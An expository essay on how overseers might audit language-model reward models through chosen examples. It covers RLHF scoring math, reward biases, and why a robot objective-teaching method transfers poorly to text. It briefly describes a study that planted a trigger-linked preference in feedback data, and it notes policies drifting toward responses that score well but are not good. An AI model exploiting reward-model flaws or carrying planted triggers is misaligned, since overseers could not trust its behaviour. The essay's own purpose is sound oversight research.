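# Choosing revealing examples to audit reward models of language models and AI agents

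## What is a learned reward model, and why inspect it through examples?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The network learns its scoring rule from many thousands of human judgements. The rule is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights, so an overseer, the person who must understand what the reward model favours, cannot simply read it. An overseer can still look at examples, meaning particular responses and the scores they receive.

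Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow users' instructions. Next, people compare responses, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the language model responds to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this step the language model is called the "policy", the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT was patterned on, used roughly 10,000 worked examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

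### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from comparisons in which a rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one. It is usually a language model with one small layer on top, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

To get from choices to numbers, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

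$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the prediction.

During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and about 1.70 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm changes the weights to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. This widens the gap between the two scores in a pair where raters agree with the model, and narrows or reverses it where they disagree.

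Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by Bradley–Terry scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that such scores exist if and only if the log odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero. If raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no three scores reproduce those preferences, and training produces a compromise. More importantly for an overseer, the paper also shows that, without further assumptions, comparisons cannot separate raters' considered judgements from their habits. If raters have a default liking for familiar formats or concise answers, whether or not they have thought about the content, the formula can fit that liking, and it becomes part of the score.

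### Scores compare answers to the same prompt

Adding 10 changed nothing because both responses answered the same prompt, so their rewards rose by the same amount. The constant can also differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that pairwise training supervises only differences between rewards, so adding a constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. If a sonnet scores 7 and an answer to a tax question scores 3, the training objective gives no reason to call the sonnet the better response. The constant also doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, where a developer draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

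People do compare scores across prompts, though, for instance to filter a large dataset down to its best responses. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how the offsets affect this filtering. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each, scored all the responses with six open reward models, and kept each model's top 30 percent, or 454 responses. The kept sets had an average helpfulness rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random choice. Then they estimated each prompt's offset from the average score of separate reference responses to that prompt, and subtracted it. This left the order within every prompt unchanged, but it changed between 23 and 50 percent of the kept set and lowered the set's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model.

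So in practice the offsets carried some information about which prompts had good responses, even for the three models that learned from pairwise preferences. But the pairwise loss does not guarantee this, and neither does high accuracy within prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in their objective, the one with the best accuracy within prompts (76.1 percent, against 75.3) selected a lower-rated set across prompts than a model that had also trained on each prompt's average rating.

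A list of the highest-scoring responses from many prompts can mislead an overseer, because each score combines how well the response did on its own prompt with an arbitrary baseline for that prompt. Training determined only the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

### From scores to a policy

An overseer may want to know which responses the reward model scores highly, or what the trained policy will do. The two answers can differ, mainly because the policy starts from a language model that has already learned to continue huge amounts of human text, and the developer deliberately keeps it near that starting point. Lambert describes the usual training objective as the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift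 toward responses that score well but are not good.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. For a given prompt, the ideal policy gives each response y the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

that is, its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. (The rescaling also removes any offset that all responses to the prompt share.) Suppose the starting policy writes response A one time in a hundred and response B the other ninety-nine, and the scores are 2.0 and 0.5 as before. With β at 1, the odds of A go up by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, and its share rises from 1 percent to about 4. With β at 0.25 the factor is $e^{6}$, about 400, and the share rises to about 80 percent. The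 reward model is identical in both cases, and A ends up either a rarity or the normal answer.

Real training only approximates this solution, but the consequences carry over. A response that the reward model scores very highly may stay rare if the starting policy almost never produces it, and pretraining habits that don't affect the score survive. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* when they asked finished language models for the greatest thing ever in one word. The most probable answers leaned towards common words such as "The" and "A", which mostly reflect the statistics of English, though the researchers note that a different prompt might have helped. They regard the reward model as the more direct record of the values that went into training.

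A reward model can learn a preference that reaches the policy only weakly. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested this with feedback data that favoured responses with a distinctive flourish, such as a short run of emoji, whenever a document contained a rare marker. The marker raised the reward model's score for a response with the flourish by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, while a reward model trained without the documents showed almost no effect. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the flourish by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making it roughly 8 and 13 percent likelier. The paper divides the change in log-probability by the change in reward and reports a transmission of 17 to 23 percent. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the two quantities are on different scales and the models were small (about two billion parameters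 or fewer), but the gap is clear.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces the same chain in theory, with a systematic shift in raters' judgements changing the fitted scores and then the policy. It treats the last step as amplification, whereas Chen and colleagues found attenuation. The formula allows both, since a small β magnifies a gap in scores and a large β shrinks it. According to *Rater State Bias*, nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real RLHF systems.

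The starting policy matters too. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models against the same reward model. The first model's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, and the second's from 301 to 318. Someone who had studied only the reward model could perhaps have predicted that responses would get longer, but hardly that one model's would grow by 57 words and the other's by 17.

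Scores can also come from sources other than learned reward models. Developers often train agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps, on the judgments of another language model, task-specific rubrics, or automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. These methods also have a gap between the scoring rule and the behaviour it produces.

### What a score and a benchmark average leave out

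An overseer who cares only about the reward model can use its weights to score any text, but the output is a single number. The last layer computes this number as a fixed weighted sum of the thousands of components in the model's internal description of the response. Liu and colleagues point out that a preferred response may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. The gap in scores does not show whether the preferred response scored higher because it was longer, more confident, or correct.

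A reward model can also score well on a benchmark while misjudging one kind of pair badly. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) defines as the share of test pairs in which the response that people preferred gets the higher score. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs might include 50 that compare a good, plain response with a worse, polished one. A reward model that gets 90 percent of the other pairs right but only 20 percent of those 50 would still score 86.5 percent overall, 3.5 points below a model that gets 90 percent of all pairs right.

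Real reward models show gaps like this between tests. Liu and colleagues report one that chose correctly in 73.9 percent of pairs on a benchmark of judging biases, but in 22.9 percent on a set of real user comparisons in which style and preference conflict. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The second set was built to be close to a worst case, so the 22.9 percent is a poor guide to everyday use. It does show that polish had a large effect on the model's scores, which the benchmark result doesn't reveal.

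Reward models that rank highly on benchmarks can still be biased. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, including the leader of the widely used benchmark RewardBench 2, and found biases in all of them, including the familiar ones towards length and overconfidence. They tested for length bias using school maths questions with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a long-winded correct answer. An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that they ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one, probably because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. An overseer who expected the usual bias towards length would have guessed the wrong direction for these newer models. Christian and colleagues found that ten reward models,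 nine of them from the top twenty of the original RewardBench, ranked the same one-word answers very differently, even when two models came from the same developer.

### An example as evidence about an objective

A well-chosen example can test a guess about what a reward model's score responds to. This idea has a precedent in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Lambert notes that inverse reinforcement learning is related to reward modelling, although the two fields have diverged.

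Suppose an overseer has three equally likely guesses about what a reward model favours: correct answers, long answers or confident answers. Other properties also affect the score a little, so the overseer expects the true guess to predict the winner of a pair 82 percent of the time. In the first pair, the model scores a long, confident, correct answer above a short, hesitant, wrong one. All three guesses predicted this equally well, so the overseer learns nothing about which is true. In the second pair, the model scores a short, hesitant, correct answer above a long, confident, wrong one. Only the first guess predicted this, so by Bayes' rule its probability rises from 33 percent to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.18 + 0.18), or about 69 percent. The second pair is an informative example because it makes the other two guesses less likely.

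This calculation can mislead an overseer whose list of guesses leaves out the right one. Suppose the reward model might favour short answers, a guess that was not on the list. The second pair fits that guess as well as it fits correctness, so with four guesses the two would be tied at 41 percent after that pair alone. If the model really did favour short answers, an overseer who never thought of brevity would be 69 percent sure of the wrong explanation. The first pair, which was useless before, now helps because a preference for short answers predicted the opposite result. After both pairs, correctness stands at about 60 percent. How much an example teaches therefore depends on which guesses the overseer supplies.

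Robotics researchers have used this reasoning to build a method for selecting a few demonstrations to teach people a robot's objective, which the researchers already know.

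## How does a robot choose examples that teach people its objective?

A self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn can brake and slip in behind another car, or accelerate and cut in front. A passenger could learn which it tends to do by riding along for hours or days, but most of that time would teach little. On an empty highway, a cautious car and a pushy one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for choosing the scenes that teach a passenger fastest. The researchers first presented it in 2017, and Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), gives a longer account.

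### From weights to driving to beliefs

The car's objective is a reward function, a formula that scores ways of driving. It is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a behaviour. The five features are closeness to the other car, squared acceleration, departure from the starting speed, amount of turning, and distance from the goal. The weights set the trade-offs between them. For example, a car with a large penalty on closeness hangs back, while one with a small penalty squeezes through gaps.

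Call the weights θ, and call the feature totals over a whole trajectory μ(ξ), where the trajectory ξ is the car's full path through one scene. The car takes the trajectory with the highest reward that is possible in its environment E, meaning the lanes, the other car's movements and the car's own goal:

$$\xi^{\theta}_E = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \theta^\top \mu(\xi)$$

A passenger sees the trajectory but never the weights. To predict what a passenger would conclude, the method needs a learner model, an assumed account of how a person updates beliefs after an example. Huang and colleagues assume that people do inverse reinforcement learning and reason backwards from driving to weights by Bayes' rule:

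$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

The term $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is how plausible the person would find the driving if the car had weights θ. Weights can take infinitely many values, so the researchers sampled 1,000 candidate settings and assumed that a person initially considers them equally likely.

The algorithm chooses examples one at a time. For every environment on a list, it works out how the car would drive there and how strongly the learner would believe in the car's true weights after seeing that drive. It adds the environment that gives the highest belief, updates the learner, and repeats the process. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no environment would raise the belief.

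Picking the best next example at each step does not always produce the best set, but Huang shows that it comes close when the learner initially considers every candidate objective equally likely and only rules candidates out. An example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it later can never rule out more of the remaining candidates than showing it earlier.

### Three driving styles and three scenes

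A small invented example illustrates the loop. Suppose the reward has only two features, closeness to other cars and delay, and equals −(w × closeness) − delay. A defensive car has w = 3, a moderate car has w = 1 and an aggressive car has w = 0.2. The real car is moderate, and the passenger initially assigns a probability of 1/3 to each style. The table gives the reward of each option under each style, with the option each car would take in bold.

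| Scene | Option (closeness, delay) | Defensive | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Drive on (0, 0) | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Contested merge | Cut in ahead (4, 0) | −12 | −4 | **−0.8** |
| Contested merge | Drop in behind (1, 2) | **−5** | **−3** | −2.2 |
| Slow car ahead | Stay behind it (0, 6) | **−6** | −6 | −6 |
| Slow car ahead | Pass it (3, 1) | −10 | **−4** | **−1.6** |

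On the empty road, all three driving styles look the same, so the passenger's beliefs stay at 1/3 each. In the contested merge, the moderate car drops in behind. An aggressive car would have cut in ahead, so the passenger rules that style out and assigns 1/2 to each of the other two. Then the car comes up behind a slow one and passes it. A defensive car would have stayed behind, so only the moderate style is left.

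The algorithm could start with either the merge or the slow car, because each alone raises belief in the moderate style from 1/3 to 1/2. It would then pick the other one and would never pick the empty road.

The two useful scenes also limit w without any list of styles. Dropping in behind is the better option only if w is at least 0.67, and passing is better only if w is at most 1.67. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes related methods that use such limits directly. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) chose the demonstrations that most reduced the range of possible weights. Brown and Niekum (2019) looked for a small set of demonstrations that together impose every limit the robot's behaviour can impose. Unlike the method of Huang and colleagues, these methods don't need the true weights to be on a list of candidates. But they assume an idealised learner who infers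 everything that a demonstration implies.

### Learners who miss small differences

In the invented merge, the defensive and the moderate car made the same move, but in a realistic simulator they would drive differently. The defensive car would probably leave a slightly larger gap. An exact learner, who knows the best trajectory for every setting of the weights, would notice the difference and need no second scene. In the driving study, the algorithm found a scene where the true weights led to a trajectory at least slightly different from that of any other candidate weights, so it chose that one example for the exact learner and stopped.

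People cannot see or calculate that precisely. The researchers therefore built approximate learners, who compare the driving they saw with the driving that a candidate would have produced. If the two are close enough, the candidate survives. Closeness can mean three things:

- **Reward distance** is the reward that the candidate's own best trajectory would earn, minus the reward of the observed one, both under the candidate's weights. In the contested merge, the aggressive style gives −0.8 to its own choice and −2.2 to what the passenger saw, a distance of 1.4.
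- **Euclidean distance** is the average physical gap between the two trajectories, moment by moment. It describes a person who confuses paths that look alike.
- **Strategy distance** is zero if both trajectories use the same manoeuvre, such as merging behind, and infinite if they don't. It describes a person who remembers only the manoeuvre.

The researchers also tried two ways for a distance d to change beliefs. A deterministic learner rules out a candidate when d exceeds a tolerance τ. A probabilistic learner instead multiplies its belief in each candidate by $e^{-\lambda d}$, so belief falls as distance grows, but reaches zero only if d is infinite. The two are equivalent under the strategy distance, which is always zero or infinite, so there are five different approximate learners.

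For a probabilistic learner with reward distance and λ = 1, belief in the aggressive style falls to 11 percent after the contested merge, instead of zero. After the slow car, belief in the moderate style is 79 percent. Showing the merge again raises it to 93 percent, though an exact learner would gain nothing from the repeat. This is why the approximate learners get more examples.

The researchers chose τ and λ by trying powers of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$, rather than by measuring them in people. For each learner, they kept the value that led to the most distinct examples while still raising belief in the true weights by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. They reasoned that people are teachable but need more than one or two examples. That assumption is plausible, but it partly builds in the conclusion that several examples help.

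Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues tested each set of examples on all the simulated learners. The sets built for a Euclidean learner worked best across the other learners. The exact learner found the true weights from any set, even a random one. They took this as a sign that the exact model does not describe people accurately, since people presumably learn better from some examples than from others.

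### What happened with real people

The study simulated a robot car sharing a three-lane highway with one other car. Varying the robot car's goal and the other car's lane, position and speed produced 21,216 environments. In 14,144 of them, the robot car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car. The rest were 3,536 merges, 1,768 scenes with the other car in front and 1,768 with the other car behind. In each of these three types, the robot car could respond with one of two manoeuvres, such as speeding up or changing lanes when the other car was behind.

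The researchers recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped 30 who could not say what the car's two possible goals were, which left 161. Each person watched the examples chosen for one learner model, either the exact one or one of the five approximate ones. They then saw six new scenes with four possible trajectories each. For each scene, they picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

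People scored best with the examples chosen for the deterministic Euclidean learner, significantly better than with the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). The examples for most of the other approximate learners led to scores little better than the exact learner's, though there were more of them. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03). Huang suggests that Euclidean distance did well because people keep considering a guess about the objective when the driving looks like what that guess would produce, regardless of the driving's reward.

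The p-value may be too low, because the researchers picked the deterministic Euclidean learner for having the best scores of the five and then used the same scores to compare it with the exact learner. A simple correction for choosing the best of five would raise the p-value to about 0.125.

A harder test compares chosen examples with those a passenger would come across anyway. Another group, with 28 people after exclusions, watched the car in eight random environments. Because two-thirds of the environments contain no interaction, this group saw as many examples as any other group had, to give random selection a fair chance. Examples chosen for the best approximate learner led to higher scores than random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for the exact learner seemed to do worse than random ones.

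### Why one-sided examples misled people

The researchers then broke the scores down by manoeuvre. People did well on test scenes where the right answer was a manoeuvre they had already watched. Those who had seen only the opposite manoeuvre did worse than people who had seen neither.

In the invented example, suppose a passenger sees the moderate car merge behind in two contested merges and concludes that it always does. In the next merge, the other car is much further back. Merging ahead has a closeness of 1 and no delay, while merging behind has a closeness of 1 and a delay of 4. The moderate car merges ahead because −1 is higher than −5, but the passenger predicts that it will merge behind. Someone who had never seen the car merge would not have this rule to misapply. The scoring may also have widened the gap, since a confident wrong answer loses more points than a hesitant one.

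The learner models could not predict this. They treat each time the car merges behind as evidence about the weights, and the right weights predict that it will merge ahead when there is room. People seem to have learned something closer to a habit than a trade-off.

To measure the effect, the researchers counted the helpful examples for each manoeuvre. The count is the number of times a person saw the manoeuvre or, if they never saw it, minus the number of times they saw its opposite. Someone who saw two merges ahead and none behind would have a count of +2 for a test of merging ahead and −2 for a test of merging behind. The count correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83). However, the researchers devised it after seeing the pattern, and the correlation is between group averages, so the count would predict a single person's answers less well. The same group, Huang, Held and colleagues,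 had already argued in a workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, that coverage matters as well as a model of noisy learning.

Coverage here means showing at least one example of each distinct kind of behaviour. The researchers added it to the quantity that the algorithm maximises:

$$P(\theta^* \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) + \nu \times (\text{number of manoeuvres shown})$$

Here θ* is the car's true weights. The factor ν is 0 while another example would noticeably raise belief in them, then switches to 1. So the algorithm first picks the examples that teach the weights best, then adds the most informative scene for each missing manoeuvre.

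They tested this with two new groups, totaling 53 people after exclusions, and compared them with the earlier groups. Examples that combined coverage with the deterministic Euclidean learner did significantly better than random examples (p = 0.049). Examples that used coverage alone, with one chosen at random for each of eight kinds of driving, did not (p = 0.159). Huang concludes that the method needs both parts, but notes that the significant result was not corrected for multiple comparisons.

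The evidence for coverage is better than the evidence for the learner model. Coverage has support from a strong pattern in the first study and a marginal overall effect in the follow-up (p = 0.07). The evidence for adding the learner model to coverage is weak, because it is only that one coverage group differed significantly from the random-examples group and the other didn't. Huang doesn't report a direct comparison between the two coverage groups, which would have been the proper test.

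Huang also tried to build a better model of the learner. It combines inference about weights with memory of similar scenes, and rates a trajectory as likely only when it is likely under both. The correlation between its predictions and people's confidence ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for inference alone and 0.40 for memory alone. Huang tested the combined model only against answers already collected, and did not use it to choose new examples and show them to new people.

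### What the method takes for granted

More recent work on teaching people what robots will do keeps much of this structure. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that a person infers the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. One illustration is a robot vacuum that balances path length against distance from the furniture.

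The method of Huang and colleagues depends on six things, several of which are harder to come by when the behaviour is text:

1. **Known features.** The researchers and the person must have the same features in mind. When Huang simulated learners who ignored acceleration or turning, teaching became much less effective, and exact learners often struck out the correct trade-offs because the driving no longer fitted them. Learners who considered one feature too many did as well as before, but Huang counted them as correct whatever weight they gave the extra feature.

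2. **Optimal behaviour that a computer can find.** The algorithm needs the best trajectory for every candidate in every environment. Huang's team computed all of these in advance, after which choosing a set of examples took less than a minute. The robot must also really behave optimally. Huang says that the method does not directly apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation, because nothing guarantees that they optimise any objective.

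3. **A list of environments.** The algorithm can only choose from scenes that someone has already described. The highway scenes came from six settings, each with a short list of values, so a computer could go through all of them.

4. **A learner model.** Examples that suit the assumed learner can fail with a different one. When Huang simulated learners who were twice as reluctant to discard candidates, their belief in the true weights stayed close to zero whichever examples they saw.

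5. **A distance between behaviours.** Comparing two trajectories moment by moment is easy when both last equally long and consist of positions on a road. The strategy distance and the coverage term also need a list of distinct manoeuvres, which the researchers defined with hand-picked rules.

6. **A small hypothesis set.** This is the list of candidate objectives that the learner is assumed to consider, and the true objective has to be on it. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the list. A thousand candidates were enough for five weights, but covering more features equally finely would take many more, since every added weight multiplies the number of combinations.

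## Which assumptions of the robot method fail when behaviour is text?

On paper, the car's objective and a typical reward model have the same form. Both are weighted sums, which a reward model computes in its last layer. *HARVE* (2026), a method for editing that layer so that cheap tricks earn less reward, writes the score of a response y to a prompt x as

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$$

Here h(x, y) is the network's internal state at the end of the text, a list of numbers, and w is a list of weights of the same length. Both lists have 4,096 entries in the eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model examined in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026). If the entries of h(x, y) replaced closeness, acceleration and the car's other features, the method of Huang and colleagues would seem to apply unchanged.

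A few reward models do not fit the formula directly. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf examined, scores 19 objectives separately and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w. *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, does better with two layers on top than with one. The second layer still computes a weighted sum, so the formula holds if h is the output of the first.

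### Weights without named features

The shared linear form proves less than it seems to, because any scoring rule can be written as a weighted sum of one feature, its own score. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) notes that a linear reward is no real restriction, since the features can be arbitrarily complex. The robot method also needs a person who knows the features. A passenger can see the gap to the next car, but a reader can't tell the value of entry 2,317 of h by looking at a response. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls these final-layer activations "typically opaque".

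The same state can also be written with different entries. Suppose h has two entries with weights 3 and 1, so the score is 3h₁ + h₂. The state can also be described by the sum a = h₁ + h₂ and the difference b = h₁ − h₂, and the score is then 2a + b. Both descriptions give every response the same score, so the scores give no reason to prefer either one.

Brown and colleagues show how useful shared features are for designing a short "driver's test", which a person can use to check whether a robot's objective is compatible with their own. They prove that such a test exists for several kinds of question if the robot acts optimally and its reward is linear in features that the person also knows. For example, the tester can ask for the reward in particular situations or for the robot's preferences between trajectories. If the tester can ask for the weights on those features, one question is enough.

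An overseer who has the reward model's files can ask all of these questions, because they can read the weights and have the model score any text. The model's rankings also always match its objective, since it ranks A above B exactly when its formula does. The overseer lacks only features shared with the model, and without them the 4,096 weights don't correspond to anything a person recognises. An overseer who can only watch a trained policy has a harder job, since Brown and colleagues find that exact verification is impossible when the tester can ask only for actions.

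Recent robotics work still starts from features that someone has supplied. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot compares every subset of a list of candidate features to work out which ones a person's demonstrations left unclear. Five features have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so the list has to stay short. The researchers use a language model to judge which features matter for a task. A language model could also propose features of text, such as length or politeness, which is one way to start adapting the robot method.

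### How many comparisons fix the weights?

Suppose, generously, that a learner could see every entry of h. When the reward model scores response A above response B, the learner finds out one thing about w:

$$w^\top (h_A - h_B) > 0$$

If there are two weights, comparing two responses that differ only in the first entry shows the sign of the first weight, and comparing two that differ only in the second entry shows the sign of the second. All four combinations of signs are possible, so the first result doesn't help predict the second. The learner may be able to predict the result for a third pair from the first two. If both weights are positive and response A is ahead on both entries, A must win. If A is ahead on one entry and behind on the other, the result still depends on which weight is larger.

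The same reasoning works for any number of weights d. Up to d comparisons can be linearly independent, meaning that no difference $h_A - h_B$ is a weighted sum of the others. If d such differences form the rows of a matrix D, then D has an inverse, so for any list of score gaps z, the weights $w = D^{-1}z$ produce those gaps. Every pattern of winners is therefore possible. With 4,096 weights, someone who has seen the results of 4,095 independent comparisons may still have no basis for predicting the next one.

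Beyond d comparisons the possibilities narrow, though slowly. If any d of the differences are independent, a standard formula counts the patterns of n winners that some w can produce:

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

| Comparisons | Conceivable patterns | Possible with 5 weights | Possible with 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,072 | 1,048,576 |
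| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 463,052 | about 10¹⁵ |

With five weights, only about 1 percent of the conceivable patterns of results from twenty comparisons can occur, so the early results largely determine the later ones. With 4,096 weights, the share of patterns that can occur does not fall to half until there are 8,192 comparisons. At a minute per pair, even 4,096 comparisons would take a person 68 hours.

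Research on learning from comparisons finds the same dependence on d. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) report that the best achievable error after n comparisons is proportional to d/n. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) notes that at least d samples are needed. The dependence can remain even when a teacher picks the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) proves that teaching a simple linear classifier its decision boundary takes a number of examples proportional to d.

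Each example also gives more information about the reward in driving than in text. A trajectory is evidence that the car's reward function scores it above every other trajectory possible in that scene, which can put many limits on the weights at once. That is how one scene could be enough for the exact learner in the driving study. A pair of responses gives only one limit, and a ranking of ten gives nine.

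The counting argument, however, assumes a learner that keeps every set of weights that fits the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) shows that other learners can need far fewer examples. If a learner has to place a threshold on a line and keeps every threshold that fits, no finite number of examples will pin it down exactly. A support vector machine, a standard algorithm that puts the boundary midway between the nearest examples on either side, needs only two, one on each side of the threshold and equally far from it. More generally, a learner that prefers small weights can learn the decision boundary of a linear rule from one or two examples, whatever the number of weights.

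For a reward model, the matching trick would be a single pair whose difference in h points exactly along w. The teacher would have to be able to build any h, but an overseer's helper can only use states that some real text produces. A person would also have to infer weights the way that algorithm does, which seems far-fetched for 4,096 unnamed numbers.

The figure of 4,096 is also an upper limit. Yao and colleagues point out that the relevant number is how many independent directions the compared responses differ in. If the responses in a collection differ in only 50 directions, 50 replaces 4,096. But an auditor then learns nothing from the comparisons about how the reward model scores differences in the remaining directions, and training could push a policy into some of those directions.

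### What if only a few directions matter?

Yao and colleagues argue that preferences are often sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero. For example, people may choose a phone mostly by its price, camera and software, although phones differ in thousands of ways. If only s of the d weights matter, they prove that the best achievable error is proportional to s·log(d/s)/n instead of d/n. With s = 10 and d = 4,096, s·log₂(d/s) is about 87.

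A rough count gives a similar number. There are about 2⁹⁸ ways to choose ten entries out of 4,096, and each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so a learner needs about 98 comparisons to find the ten entries from the results alone. A patient person could read that many pairs in an afternoon.

But neither number is a forecast, because the guarantee that Yao and colleagues prove also contains a constant, about 1,300 in their example, where score gaps never exceed 1. With ten relevant weights out of 4,096, it takes roughly 80,000 comparisons before the guarantee is better than what a learner achieves by calling every pair a tie. Guarantees of this kind are usually very conservative, so the real requirement is probably far lower, but the formula does not show how much lower.

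It is also unclear whether s, the number of relevant weights, is as small as ten. Yao and colleagues trained reward models on top of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model whose final state has 2,048 entries, and added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. When they trained only the last layer, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3 percent. The share of weights in use grew with the data, from about 4.5 percent (roughly 90) after 800 comparisons to about 7.5 percent (roughly 150) after 3,200. With 150 relevant weights out of 4,096, s·log(d/s) is about 700.

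In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) found that a small subset of a language model's neurons holds much of its information about things such as whether an answer is correct. This offers some indirect support for sparsity, but they studied ordinary language models, and a reward model's last layer may work differently.

The main weakness of the sparse reply is that the learner has to know the directions. Yao and colleagues assume a fixed and known way of turning each response into features. Without that condition, sparsity is trivial, because every linear reward model depends on exactly one direction, w. Telling an overseer that the reward model favours responses that lie far along w would be true but wouldn't help them. A small s helps only if the directions mean something to a person. Such directions might come from a sparse autoencoder, a network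 that rewrites h as a few active features from a large dictionary. People can then try to label those features.

Named features would also keep the number of candidate objectives manageable. The driving study used 1,000 candidates, about as many as four possible values for each of five weights would give (4⁵ = 1,024). With four values per weight, ten named features would need about a million candidates. For 4,096 weights, the number of candidates would have 2,467 digits.

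### Best responses and lists of prompts

Huang and colleagues had to know the best trajectory for each candidate objective in each scene, about 21 million trajectories in all. Nobody can do this for text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, so a response of 100 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions. The score depends on the whole text, so a computer cannot find the best response by choosing the best token at each position.

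The linear layer does allow a substitute that takes little compute. A developer can sample 64 responses from a language model and compute h once for each. Finding the highest-scoring response under each of 1,000 candidate objectives then takes only 64,000 weighted sums. An algorithm could look for prompts on which the highest-scoring response differs between the true weights and the rival weights, much as the robot's algorithm looked for revealing scenes.

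This finds only the best response in the sample, so it will miss a much higher-scoring text that the language model almost never writes. That matters mainly if training is strong enough to make rare responses common. Simulating the policies directly would require training a new policy for every candidate objective.

The list of environments is also hard to carry over to text. Someone could write prompts the way the researchers built highway scenes, by varying settings such as the topic, the user's tone and the length of the question. Six settings with ten values each would give a million prompts, all of kinds the writer had thought of. Prompts from real users are more varied, but most are common requests, and a reward model's odd preferences may appear only on uncommon ones.

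Gaps in the list matter because they can leave a teacher without enough examples. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), which studies teaching people to classify images, gives an upper limit on the number of examples needed by a learner choosing among a finite set of linear rules. The limit depends on the acceptable error and does not grow with the number of weights, but it requires a rich pool, in which every region that the rules carve out contains enough examples. An algorithm can check whether a pool is rich for a given set of rules. If a region is empty, a teacher of text has to write an example that falls in it, and nobody knows what to write when the directions are unnamed.

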